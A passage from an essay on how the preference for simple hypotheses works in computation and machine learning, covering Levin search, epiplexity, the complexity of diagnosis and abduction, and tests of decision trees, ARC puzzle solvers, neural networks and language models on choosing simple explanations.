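over all programs p that print s and stop. Doubling the running time therefore costs one bit. Suppose that a 100-bit program prints a string in 2⁶⁰ steps and a 140-bit program prints it in 2¹⁰ steps. The 100-bit program is shorter, but by Levin's measure it scores 160, while the other scores 150.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure is computable, because we know when to stop running a program. If we already have a program that scores 1,000, a 300-bit program that has run for more than 2⁷⁰⁰ steps cannot score lower, even if it would eventually halt.

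Levin also described a way to search for programs in rounds. In round k, the search runs each program of length l ≤ k from its start for up to 2^(k−l) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. If no program is the beginning of another, the Kraft inequality implies that round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total.

A program of length l that needs t steps will finish in the first round where 2^(k−l) is at least t. In that round 2ᵏ is less than 2 × 2ˡ × t, and all the earlier rounds together take at most as long again. The search therefore finds the program's answer in fewer than

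4 × 2ˡ × t steps,

if t includes the time needed to check the answer. You don't need to know which program is best. As the problems get larger, t grows but 2ˡ stays the same, so the search is as fast as the best program except for a constant factor. This is the sense in which Levin's search is optimal.

The constant factor makes Levin's search impractical. If the best program has 100 bits, the factor is about 5 × 10³⁰, so a problem that the program solves in a microsecond could take the search over ten million times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is also short, since Harman's polynomial takes 140 bits at five bits per symbol. Levin's search also doesn't necessarily select the shortest program, because a program that runs a thousand times faster can be about ten bits longer and still finish first.

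We can instead fix a time limit and look for the shortest program that prints the data within it. We can check a proposed program by running it. If the limit is reasonable, this puts the problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions we can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that we can solve quickly, and nobody knows whether P and NP are the same.

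cplxphil (2009), in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem*, an online forum post, quotes the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on what would follow if they were. Learning would become easy, Fortnow wrote, because we could "simply find the smallest program consistent with the data". That is right about the search, but we would still have to choose a language, and the smallest program in it could still be wrong about the future.

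### Simplicity for an observer with limited time

Levin's measure counts the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it. The difference matters for the pseudorandom generators used in cryptography, which turn a short secret seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a 5,000-bit generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits in about 2³⁰ steps. The Levin complexity of the output is then at most about 5,000 + 256 + 30 = 5,286. But someone who doesn't know the seed might have to try 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so to them the string is effectively random.

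Finzi and colleagues define a measure for observers in this position, which they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Let X be data from some random source and let T be a time limit. Consider every program P that can calculate the probability of any possible data set, and generate samples, within the limit. Now choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The epiplexity of the source is the length of the chosen program, and measures how much structure the observer can find. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer. Together the two terms are Rissanen's two-part description with a time limit, except that we choose the program before the source produces the data, so the observer can't write the seed into it.

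A source that produces either 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability, has little of either quantity. A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can describe a fair coin. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator looks almost the same as coin tosses to any observer whose time is limited to a fixed power of the data's size. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which is widely believed but which nobody has proved.)

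An observer with limited time may also need a hypothesis that is more complicated than the truth. In Conway's Game of Life, a few short rules determine which squares of a grid are on or off at each step. Someone with unlimited time could predict any later position exactly by applying the rules, but someone with less time can instead learn which shapes tend to appear, how they move and what happens when they collide. Describing these patterns takes far more bits than describing the rules, but the patterns give useful predictions sooner.

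Peirce wanted to test the simplest hypothesis first partly because its consequences are the easiest to deduce. This need not be true if "simplest" means shortest. The Game of Life shows that a short hypothesis can have consequences that take an enormous amount of work to deduce.

A time limit can also make the order of description matter. If we know all the probabilities and have unlimited time, describing the barometer first and then the storms takes the same number of bits as the reverse. But cryptographers rely on functions whose output is easy to calculate from the input, while the input is hard to work out from the output. If we describe the output of such a function first, a short and fast program may not be able to use it when describing the input. Finzi and colleagues mention that language models learn English text better in its normal order than in reverse.

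Epiplexity still requires a choice of reference computer, and it adds a second choice, the time limit. Nobody can search through all the programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. They train a network on the data and add up how many more bits it needed for each item during training than it would need once trained. They describe this method as heuristic. A more rigorous method usually gives lower values, but the two mostly agree about which data sets have more structure.

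They propose the measure for choosing training data, not hypotheses, and they point out that a network may extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task. The idea is still useful here because it distinguishes the shortest possible description from the shortest one a given observer could use, a distinction Kolmogorov complexity does not make.

### Searching through combinations

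Diagnosis programs choose from a fixed list of causes, so they don't have to worry about endless loops. But a list of 100 diseases has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Whether a program can avoid checking them all depends on what we ask it to find and on how the causes interact:

| Task | Causes never conflict | Some causes exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| Find any explanation | Easy | NP-hard |
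| Find a minimal explanation | Easy | NP-hard |
| Find an explanation with the fewest causes | NP-hard | NP-hard |

If causes never conflict, a program can find an explanation with very little computation. It starts by assuming that the patient has every disease on the list. If all the diseases together don't account for the symptoms, no smaller set will. If they do, the program gets a minimal explanation by going through the list once and dropping each disease if the remaining ones still account for the symptoms. This takes 100 checks for a list of 100 diseases. One pass is enough because a disease that was needed earlier is still needed at the end, when fewer others remain to replace it.

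The result can be far from the smallest explanation. Suppose one disease would explain all ten of a patient's symptoms, and ten other diseases would each explain a different one. If you drop the single disease first, you end up with the other ten.

Finding the fewest diseases that explain a patient's symptoms is the same problem as set cover, which asks for the smallest number of sets that together contain every item on a list. Each disease corresponds to the set of symptoms it can cause. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that set cover is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for finding the smallest such set of diseases could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

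### How good is the greedy method?

A natural shortcut, called the greedy method, is to keep adding whichever disease explains the most symptoms that are still unexplained. Suppose there are six symptoms. Disease D can cause symptoms 2 to 5, E can cause 1 to 3, and F can cause 4 to 6. The greedy method picks D first, because it explains four symptoms, and then adds E and F to explain symptoms 1 and 6, although E and F alone would have been enough. In this example we could notice afterwards that D is unnecessary, but in others the greedy method finds an explanation from which no disease can be removed, even though a smaller explanation exists.

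There is a limit to how badly it can do. If k diseases can explain all the symptoms, they can also explain whatever is left at any stage, so at least one of them explains at least 1/k of it. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the unexplained symptoms. If there are m symptoms at the start, the number left after t steps is at most

m × (1 − 1/k)ᵗ.

Once this falls below 1, no symptoms are left unexplained. With 100 symptoms and a smallest explanation of three diseases, it falls below 1 after 12 steps, so the greedy method uses at most 12 diseases. In general, the method uses at most about ln m times as many diseases as necessary. Irit Dinur and David Steurer showed in 2014 that no fast method can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P equals NP.

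A similar guarantee applies if we assign each disease a number of bits according to its rarity and choose the one that explains the most new symptoms per bit. But the guarantee is weak if we want the most probable explanation. If the best explanation totals 20 bits and the greedy method finds one that totals 40, the greedy explanation is about a million times less probable, even though it has only twice as many bits.

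### Conflicting causes and logical rules

Some causes can't occur together, such as an overactive and an underactive thyroid. We then can't begin by assuming every disease on the list, and even finding out whether an explanation exists becomes NP-hard, because diagnosis can now encode a logical puzzle called 3-SAT. In this puzzle, each condition offers three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and we have to find out whether all the conditions can be met at once. We can turn each condition into a symptom and each option into a possible cause of it, and make opposite options, such as "x is true" and "x is false", exclude each other. Any set of compatible causes that covers all the symptoms then gives a solution to the puzzle.

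In 1991, Tom Bylander and colleagues identified three main sources of difficulty: causes that exclude each other, causes that cancel each other's effects, and the requirement to find the most plausible combination. They also found a restricted class of easy problems. One easy case is when each disease takes more bits to describe than all the more common ones combined. Dropping unnecessary diseases one by one, rarest first, then gives the explanation with the fewest bits, because any explanation without the rarest disease takes fewer bits than any explanation with it.

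Many programs use logical rules instead of a table of symptoms. To check a proposed explanation, such a program has to determine whether the explanation implies the observations, and even this may be hard if the rules can take any form. In 1995 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob concluded that abduction is harder than deduction. With unrestricted rules, deciding whether an explanation exists is harder than every problem in NP, unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

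The computing time also depends on which explanation someone wants. *Abductive and Default Reasoning* shows that a program can generate some non-trivial explanations quickly, but that deciding whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis is NP-hard. A doctor who asks whether a particular disease could be part of the explanation may therefore wait much longer than one who will accept any explanation.

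*Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* considers problems in which hypotheses and observations can include the absence of something. It shows that, if P ≠ NP, only one family of rule languages has a fast method for finding explanations. In that family, a rule can only set a statement to true or false, or require two statements to have the same or opposite truth values. We can't even write that a disease causes a rash, because requiring the two to agree would exclude any other cause of the rash.

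### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Knowing that a problem is NP-hard isn't enough to establish how slow the best method must be. To estimate this, researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It holds that, for some constant c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

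In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved it false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Fortnow, gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method as 2 to the power of a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n).

As n grows, this exponent shrinks relative to n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of its model Claude found the core of a similar method on 16 October without human input. The method also counts the solutions. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof in November.

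Because the hypothesis is false, any lower limit on the running time of abduction that assumed it needs a new argument, though the limit may still be true. The classifications of problems as NP-hard still hold because they never relied on the hypothesis. Whether P equals NP is still open, because the running time of the new methods grows far faster than any fixed power of n.

The refutation also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. For example, Computational Complexity explains that it gives no faster algorithm for the travelling-salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In theory, it does speed up some diagnosis problems. If no symptom has more than three possible causes, we can translate the question "Can ten diseases explain all the symptoms?" into 3-SAT by adding only a fixed number of variables per disease, mainly to count the diseases.

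In practice, the new method changes nothing for diagnosis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the method tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input with that many. Someone may still find a version that is faster on inputs of ordinary size.

### What machines can do instead

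Restricting the language in which hypotheses are expressed can make the search manageable. If the only hypotheses are polynomials of up to the tenth degree, a program can fit all eleven models and select the one with the best score on the Bayesian information criterion. For logical rules, *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions* classifies abduction problems by which connectives the rules may contain and identifies the cases with fast methods. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published an approximation to AIXI that replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller class of prediction rules, which use only recent observations. A restricted language can let a machine find the simplest hypothesis the language can express, but a simpler or better one may lie outside it.

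Solvers keep the original problem but speed up the search by ruling out many combinations at once. To find the smallest explanation from a list of 100 causes, a program can use a solver to check whether 50 causes are enough, then 25 or 75, and so on, which takes at most seven checks. If the solver finishes, the explanation it returns has the fewest possible causes. On hard problems it may not finish, but a partial result can still show how close an explanation is to the smallest. If the solver has proved that nine causes are too few and has found an explanation with eleven, that explanation has at most one cause too many.

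A sampling program draws hypotheses at random, in proportion to how probable they are given the evidence, and averages their predictions instead of looking for a single best hypothesis. Simple hypotheses will turn up more often if the prior favours them, but the simplest may never turn up. A hypothesis with a probability of 60% is almost certain to appear in ten independent draws, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws. Missing an improbable hypothesis hardly affects the predictions, because it contributes little to the average. In practice, programs often can't make independent draws. They move from one hypothesis to a similar one, and may stay among a few mediocre hypotheses without reaching a much better one.

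Compression programs provide upper limits on Kolmogorov complexity. If such a program shortens a file considerably, the file must contain a pattern, but a file that it barely shortens may still contain one that the program can't detect. An ordinary compression program would treat the digits of π as almost random, for example. For the same reason, comparing the compressed sizes of two files doesn't reliably show which has the lower Kolmogorov complexity. One file may shrink to 500 bits and the other to 600, while their shortest programs are 480 and 300 bits long.

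A selection rule also needs hypotheses to select from. Levin's search generates its own by running every program in the language, which is why it takes so long. Most practical systems rely on a person to supply the list of causes or the family of formulas, so the true explanation can still be missing, which is van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot. A solver may prove that no smaller set of diseases in its table explains the symptoms, even though the patient's disease is missing from the table.

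## How well does choosing the simplest hypothesis work in machines?

When a machine can find the simplest hypothesis that fits some data, we can test how well that hypothesis predicts unseen data. Researchers have run such tests since the early 1990s, and many of the first used decision trees.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases by applying a series of tests. To predict whether a patient has flu, it might test for fever first and then, only if there is a fever, for a cough. Many trees usually fit the same training cases. In 1993 Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani built every tree that fitted their training data and found that, for many problems, the smallest trees were less accurate on new cases than slightly larger ones.

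In 1996 Geoffrey Webb made decision trees more complicated. Suppose every training patient with a fever was an adult with flu. The tree will also predict flu for a feverish baby, although it had no data on babies. Webb's program looked for kinds of cases that the training data didn't cover, and added branches that based their predictions on similar training cases elsewhere in the tree. The larger trees gave the same answers on the training cases, but on average they were more accurate on new ones.

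Domingos cited results like these in 1999 when he rejected the second razor, the claim that the simpler of two hypotheses with the same training error will probably predict better. The results are good evidence against judging a tree by its size, but weaker evidence against simplicity in general. Webb relied on the assumption that similar things usually belong to the same class, which can be stated in one sentence even though it takes many branches to write as a tree.

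*An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) describes how the dispute continued. In 2007 Saher Esmeir and Shaul Markovitch published evidence from decision trees supporting the second razor. In 2011 Zahálka and Železný argued that overfitting depends on how many hypotheses a program tries, not on how complex they are. Cullen Schaffer had already concluded in 1993 that a preference for simple trees is a bias that helps when it suits the subject.

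### The smallest set of rules

Most programs for learning trees or rules build them piece by piece and may miss the smallest tree or set of rules. If the result predicts badly, the cause could be the preference for simplicity or the incomplete search. Hocquette and Cropper avoided this problem by using Popper, a program that always finds the best set of logical rules in its language, by whichever measure the user chooses.

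One such rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a carriage that is short and closed. Its size is four, because it contains four basic statements: the train is eastbound, it has a carriage, the carriage is short, and the carriage is closed. Hocquette and Cropper compared seven measures on more than 1,000 tasks in 25 domains, including chess endgames, drug design and visual puzzles. These three did best overall:

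| What Popper minimised | Average accuracy on new cases | Domains where it came first or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 88% | 7 |
| Training error, then size to break ties | 87% | 15 |
| Training error plus size | 83% | 10 |

Comparing the first two rows almost directly tests the second razor, because the measures differ only in whether they choose the smallest hypothesis among those with the lowest training error. Their accuracies had a correlation of 1.00 across the domains. Breaking ties by size lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on data about drugs for Alzheimer's disease and raised it by 1 point on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule. The effect of size was statistically significant for artificial tasks but not for real data. Hocquette and Cropper suggest that people often design artificial tasks around simple rules, which agrees with Schaffer's conclusion.

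Popper works within a size limit and discards rules with obviously redundant parts, whichever measure it uses. The experiment therefore compared the smallest hypotheses with others that were already fairly small, so it does not show that size never matters.

The third measure is a rough version of description length. It was the most accurate with more than 100 positive examples, but it did badly with fewer than ten. One task used data about a university department, with 64 positive examples and 24,585 negative ones. The rule with the lowest training error had a size of 5, covered five positive examples and wrongly included two negative ones. If Popper learns no rule, it makes 64 errors. With the rule it makes 59 + 2 = 61 errors, but adding the rule's size brings the total to 66, so learning no rule is better by this measure.

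That result depends on treating an error and a basic statement as equally long. If we count bits instead, listing 64 exceptions among 24,649 examples takes about 26 bits more than listing 61. Choosing five relations from the 12 available takes about 18 bits, and specifying how they connect takes some more, so the two descriptions could be about equally long. A better encoding may therefore improve the method. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) reports that a related method, which derives lengths from explicit probabilities, significantly outperformed programs that minimise description length.

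### Solving puzzles by compression

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to test how well a system can learn a new rule from very few examples. Each puzzle contains several pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve these puzzles by compression alone. They looked for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, with any answer allowed in the missing grid. They expected the shortest such program to fill in that grid correctly, because reusing the rule behind the other grids should take fewer bits than adding a different one.

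Nobody can search through all programs, so their system, CompressARC, uses a single template. A small neural network turns a set of input numbers into predicted colours, and the system adjusts both the network and the inputs to minimise

bits to specify the inputs + bits to correct the predictions for the known grids.

This is Rissanen's two-part description in a form that a computer can improve in small steps. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes by their direction from the centre, such as red for up and blue for down. CompressARC started with 18 groups of input numbers, and by the end only four still carried information. Those four contained the positions of the lines between the boxes and the colour for each direction, much as a person might describe the rule. In some repeat runs, one of the four also lost its information, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the right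 answer.

CompressARC had no training on other puzzles. With about 20 minutes and two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while a standard network, also trained only on the puzzle it was solving, solved 0.75%. The work won third prize among the papers in a competition based on these puzzles, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The comparison with the standard network shows that the method works far better than ordinary training on so little data, but short descriptions may not explain all of the improvement. The total that CompressARC minimises leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, which Liao and Gu treat as a constant. Writing out a puzzle with four pairs of 10 × 10 grids takes only about 2,700 bits, so the weights could easily take more bits than the puzzle. The method can still work because the network treats all colours,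 rotations and reflections alike, so it can learn that "red means up" only through its inputs, which do add to the total. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand so that typical ARC rules would have short descriptions, and a network designed for other puzzles would give short descriptions to other rules.

The score is also far below what other systems achieve. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in 2026. The 54.2% that the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gave for the best models is therefore out of date. The survey also argued that progress on the puzzles had come mainly from scale, while human intelligence depends on compression.

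An explicit search for short programs can take very little computation. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a system without neural networks that looks for the programs that best compress each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

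The most successful systems do more than compress. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one in which several copies of a language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step then inspects and revises the answers. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices, none of them enough by itself. The language model had learned from a great deal of text and code before it saw a puzzle, so it did not need a hand-built language to make the right programs easy to find.

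### Why parameter counts mislead

A large neural network can have many more free parameters than training examples. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly chosen labels, and the networks learned to reproduce every label. The same kind of network, with as many parameters, predicts well on new images when trained on the correct labels. The number of parameters therefore can't explain why it memorises in one case and generalises in the other.

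Part of the explanation is that some functions are much easier for a network to represent than others. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes how Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this without any training, by setting a network's parameters at random and recording which function it computed. A function that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each of the 2⁷ possible combinations of inputs. A compression method estimates the function's complexity by counting the new patterns that appear along the string. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and most of their strings look random, but random networks produced simple functions far more often than choosing functions uniformly at random would.

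An idealised calculation shows how strong this preference has to be. Suppose there are 2ᵏ functions with a complexity of k bits, and each has a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ. We train the network on 64 of the 128 inputs. By chance, about one function in 2⁶⁴ will match all 64 answers, so at each level of complexity the accidental matches have a total weight of about

2ᵏ × 2⁻⁶⁴ × 2⁻ᵏ = 2⁻⁶⁴.

Over 128 levels of complexity, the accidental matches have a total weight of 2⁻⁵⁷. If the true function has a complexity of 30 bits, its weight is 2⁻³⁰, which is over 100 million times that total. If it has a complexity of 100 bits, the accidental matches easily outweigh it. If every function had the same weight, the network could do no better than guess on the other 64 inputs.

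*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that real networks have a preference of about this strength, enough to offset the rapid growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. The researchers also weakened the preference by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. Because they varied the preference separately from the data, this is better evidence than observing that successful networks compute simple functions.

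*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a network's bias towards simple functions helps only if the data are simple in a similar sense, and that for more random data the bias will probably make predictions worse. Hocquette and Cropper found the same condition for logical rules. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues showed that networks sometimes use only the simplest feature that predicts the training labels, even when more complicated features predict them just as well. Such a network's predictions fail if the simple feature later stops being reliable.

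Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is unique to neural networks. He recommends using a flexible set of hypotheses with a soft preference for simpler ones that fit the data, instead of excluding complicated hypotheses in advance. This is why the nine-frequency model in the wave experiment by Lotfi and colleagues did well once it had a suitable prior. Wilson also argues that existing theory can explain how well large networks predict. For example, the error bound for short codewords depends on how briefly we can describe the trained network, so a network with millions of parameters can have a useful bound if it compresses well.

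### Language models in invented worlds

A learning program can predict well without stating any hypothesis, but language models can be asked to explain observations in words. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether they give the simplest explanation. The test uses invented kinds of creature, so a model can't rely on what it learned about real animals.

A computer generates each world as a tree of kinds. Every kind can have members and properties, and members of a lower kind inherit the properties of the kinds above it. The computer then hides some facts and adds observations that those facts would explain. In one example, the model is given the facts that rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists, and that Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. It is also given the observations that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rainy. The hidden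 fact is that dalpists are rainy. In other questions, the hidden fact is that an individual belongs to a certain kind, or that one kind is a subtype of another.

An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation. It is strongly correct if it exactly matches the hidden facts, which Sun and Saparov chose to be the simplest explanation. The answer "Rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy" would be only weakly correct.

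The test used seven models and 100 questions for each set of conditions. With one hidden fact and one level in the tree, every model was right more than 80% of the time by both standards. Questions with several hidden facts were harder. Most models scored above 80% with one level but below 50% with two, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, the average question had about 47 stated facts, 20 observations and 6.6 hidden facts. At that depth, all the models explained every observation at least 20% of the time, but they very rarely found the simplest explanation.

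OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama 3 at every level. In small worlds they explained the observations almost every time but matched the hidden facts noticeably less often, and this gap grew as the worlds got larger. With 100 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The gap between explaining the observations and matching the hidden facts, however, was consistent.

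The most common error was adding unnecessary hypotheses. One model answered that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy, although the question implied that every dropant is a gomper. Other answers reversed a relationship, repeated an observation as its own explanation, or mentioned things that weren't in the question.

A short program could correct the most common error by dropping unnecessary hypotheses one at a time, as diagnosis programs do. That would make the explanation minimal, but it would not merge "rompuses are rainy" and "sarpers are rainy" into a statement about dalpists. The model would have to propose that broader hypothesis itself.

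Examples helped a little. When Sun and Saparov gave the models eight solved questions of the same size, the models found the simplest explanation more often in the larger worlds, but solved questions from the smallest worlds made no significant difference. Training a small model on such questions raised its strong accuracy by 11 points in worlds with one level and by 1.5 points in worlds with four. The models seem to have learned something about the task, but not a method that carries over to larger worlds.

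### Does the quality formula measure simplicity?

Sun and Saparov also give each answer a score for quality. They count how many times each hypothesis appears in the proofs of the observations and calculate

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hidden fact.

The score is zero if the answer leaves any observation unexplained. Their worked example uses familiar animals. The hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each has three uses, so the average is 3. Now suppose a model gives this answer:

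| Proposed hypothesis | Uses |
|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 |
| All rats are mammals | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | 1 |

The five hypotheses are used ten times in total, an average of 2 each, so the quality is 2/3, or 0.67. The answer scores lower because it replaces one statement about rodents with two narrower ones and adds a statement about cats.

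The formula rewards hypotheses that each explain a lot, so it doesn't always favour the explanation with the fewest hypotheses. Suppose the hidden fact is that dalpists are rainy, and it has three uses. Someone could instead propose that dalpists are wumpuses and that wumpuses are rainy. Each of these hypotheses also has three uses, so the quality is still 1, although the explanation now needs two assumptions. A longer explanation can even score higher than the simplest one. If one hidden fact has four uses and another has two, the average is 3. Splitting the first into two steps gives three hypotheses with 4, 4 and 2 uses, which raises the average to 3.33 and the quality to 1.11.

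Sun and Saparov defend the formula by assuming that theories with fewer assumptions are more probable. They argue that adding new assumptions must lower the score, but the example shows that it doesn't always do so. They also compared the formula with human judgement. Three people with graduate degrees in science or engineering chose the best of three explanations for each of 100 questions. The formula gave the highest score to the majority's choice 79% of the time, while a rule based on length matched that choice 51% of the time and guessing would have matched it 33% of the time. This makes the formula a reasonable guide to the answers people actually compare. However, the three people had been told to choose the most concise explanation that fitted, so their agreement with the formula isn't evidence that concise explanations are more likely to be true.

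The example with Amy, Pamela and Jerry gives another reason to doubt that link. Nobody has seen a gergit, but "dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy too. It also implies all three of the narrower hypotheses, so by Popper's argument it can't be more probable than they are together. The test rewards what Peirce called breadth, and a model that gave the narrower answer could be following his advice to be cautious. The broad answer is correct in this case because the computer generated the observations from a few general facts. A model would need that information about the world before it could prefer the broad answer on grounds of probability.

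Strong accuracy is the more reliable of the two measures because it doesn't depend on the formula. The scores also cover only the models that Sun and Saparov tested, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, though Faisal notes that it needed a special test set-up. A model that can do that would probably do better in the larger invented worlds, but the games reward an agent for acting successfully, not for stating the simplest explanation.

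### Diagnosis when tests cost money

In an ordinary diagnosis, the doctor can order more tests before choosing an explanation. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

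Harsha Nori and colleagues had introduced the system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), where it correctly diagnosed about 80% of cases from the same journal, against about 20% for physicians who were not allowed to look anything up. The system instructs a language model to act as a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the most probable diagnoses, the second chooses tests that would best distinguish between them, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work. Each test has a price, so the system can weigh what a test might reveal against its price. In the 2025 study, the system spent about 20% less than the physicians and about 70% less than o3 alone, which was almost as accurate.

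This resembles Peirce's economy of research, because the system considers the cost of testing a hypothesis as well as its probability. But none of the five roles penalises a hypothesis for complexity, whether by counting diseases or by measuring the length of the explanation. The results therefore show that a machine can diagnose very well without an explicit rule of that kind.

They don't rule out a role for simplicity. The language model may have learned from medical texts that one disease is usually a better explanation than two, and that habit might help it on the published cases, since a single unusual disease explains many of them. A better test would use cases like the earlier one of the rash and the fever, in which two common diseases together were more probable than one rare disease. A system that simply chose the explanation with the fewest diseases would get such cases wrong.

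### Can abduction be programmed?

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that human-level intelligence depends on abduction, which nobody knows how to program. He wrote that AI had relied first on deduction and then on induction from large amounts of data, and that neither can be turned into abduction. If he is right, more data and larger networks should not produce machines that form good explanations.

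The diagnostic system is a strong counterexample. Nobody gives it a list of possible diseases, so it has to propose diagnoses as well as choose between them, and in both studies it did this better than the physicians. The systems that solve ARC puzzles also propose their own rules, test them on the examples and revise them. These are the steps Peirce described, and the language models behind these systems learned to do this largely by training on data, which Larson thought could not work.

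Someone who agrees with Larson could reply that such systems only recombine explanations people have already written down. That may be true of many diagnoses, but the invented worlds were meant to rule it out. A model that infers from three observations that dalpists are rainy can't have read about dalpists. They could also object that this inference is too easy to count, and the low scores in larger worlds partly support that objection. But even in those worlds the models often find an explanation that fits, though they have trouble finding the simplest one.

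Larson's claim is easier to defend if it means that nobody can write down the rules of abduction. Popper and CompressARC follow explicit rules for choosing a hypothesis, but people designed the language each one searches in. The language models need less help of that kind, but nobody has extracted from them a rule for deciding which hypotheses to consider or how to weigh simplicity against fit.
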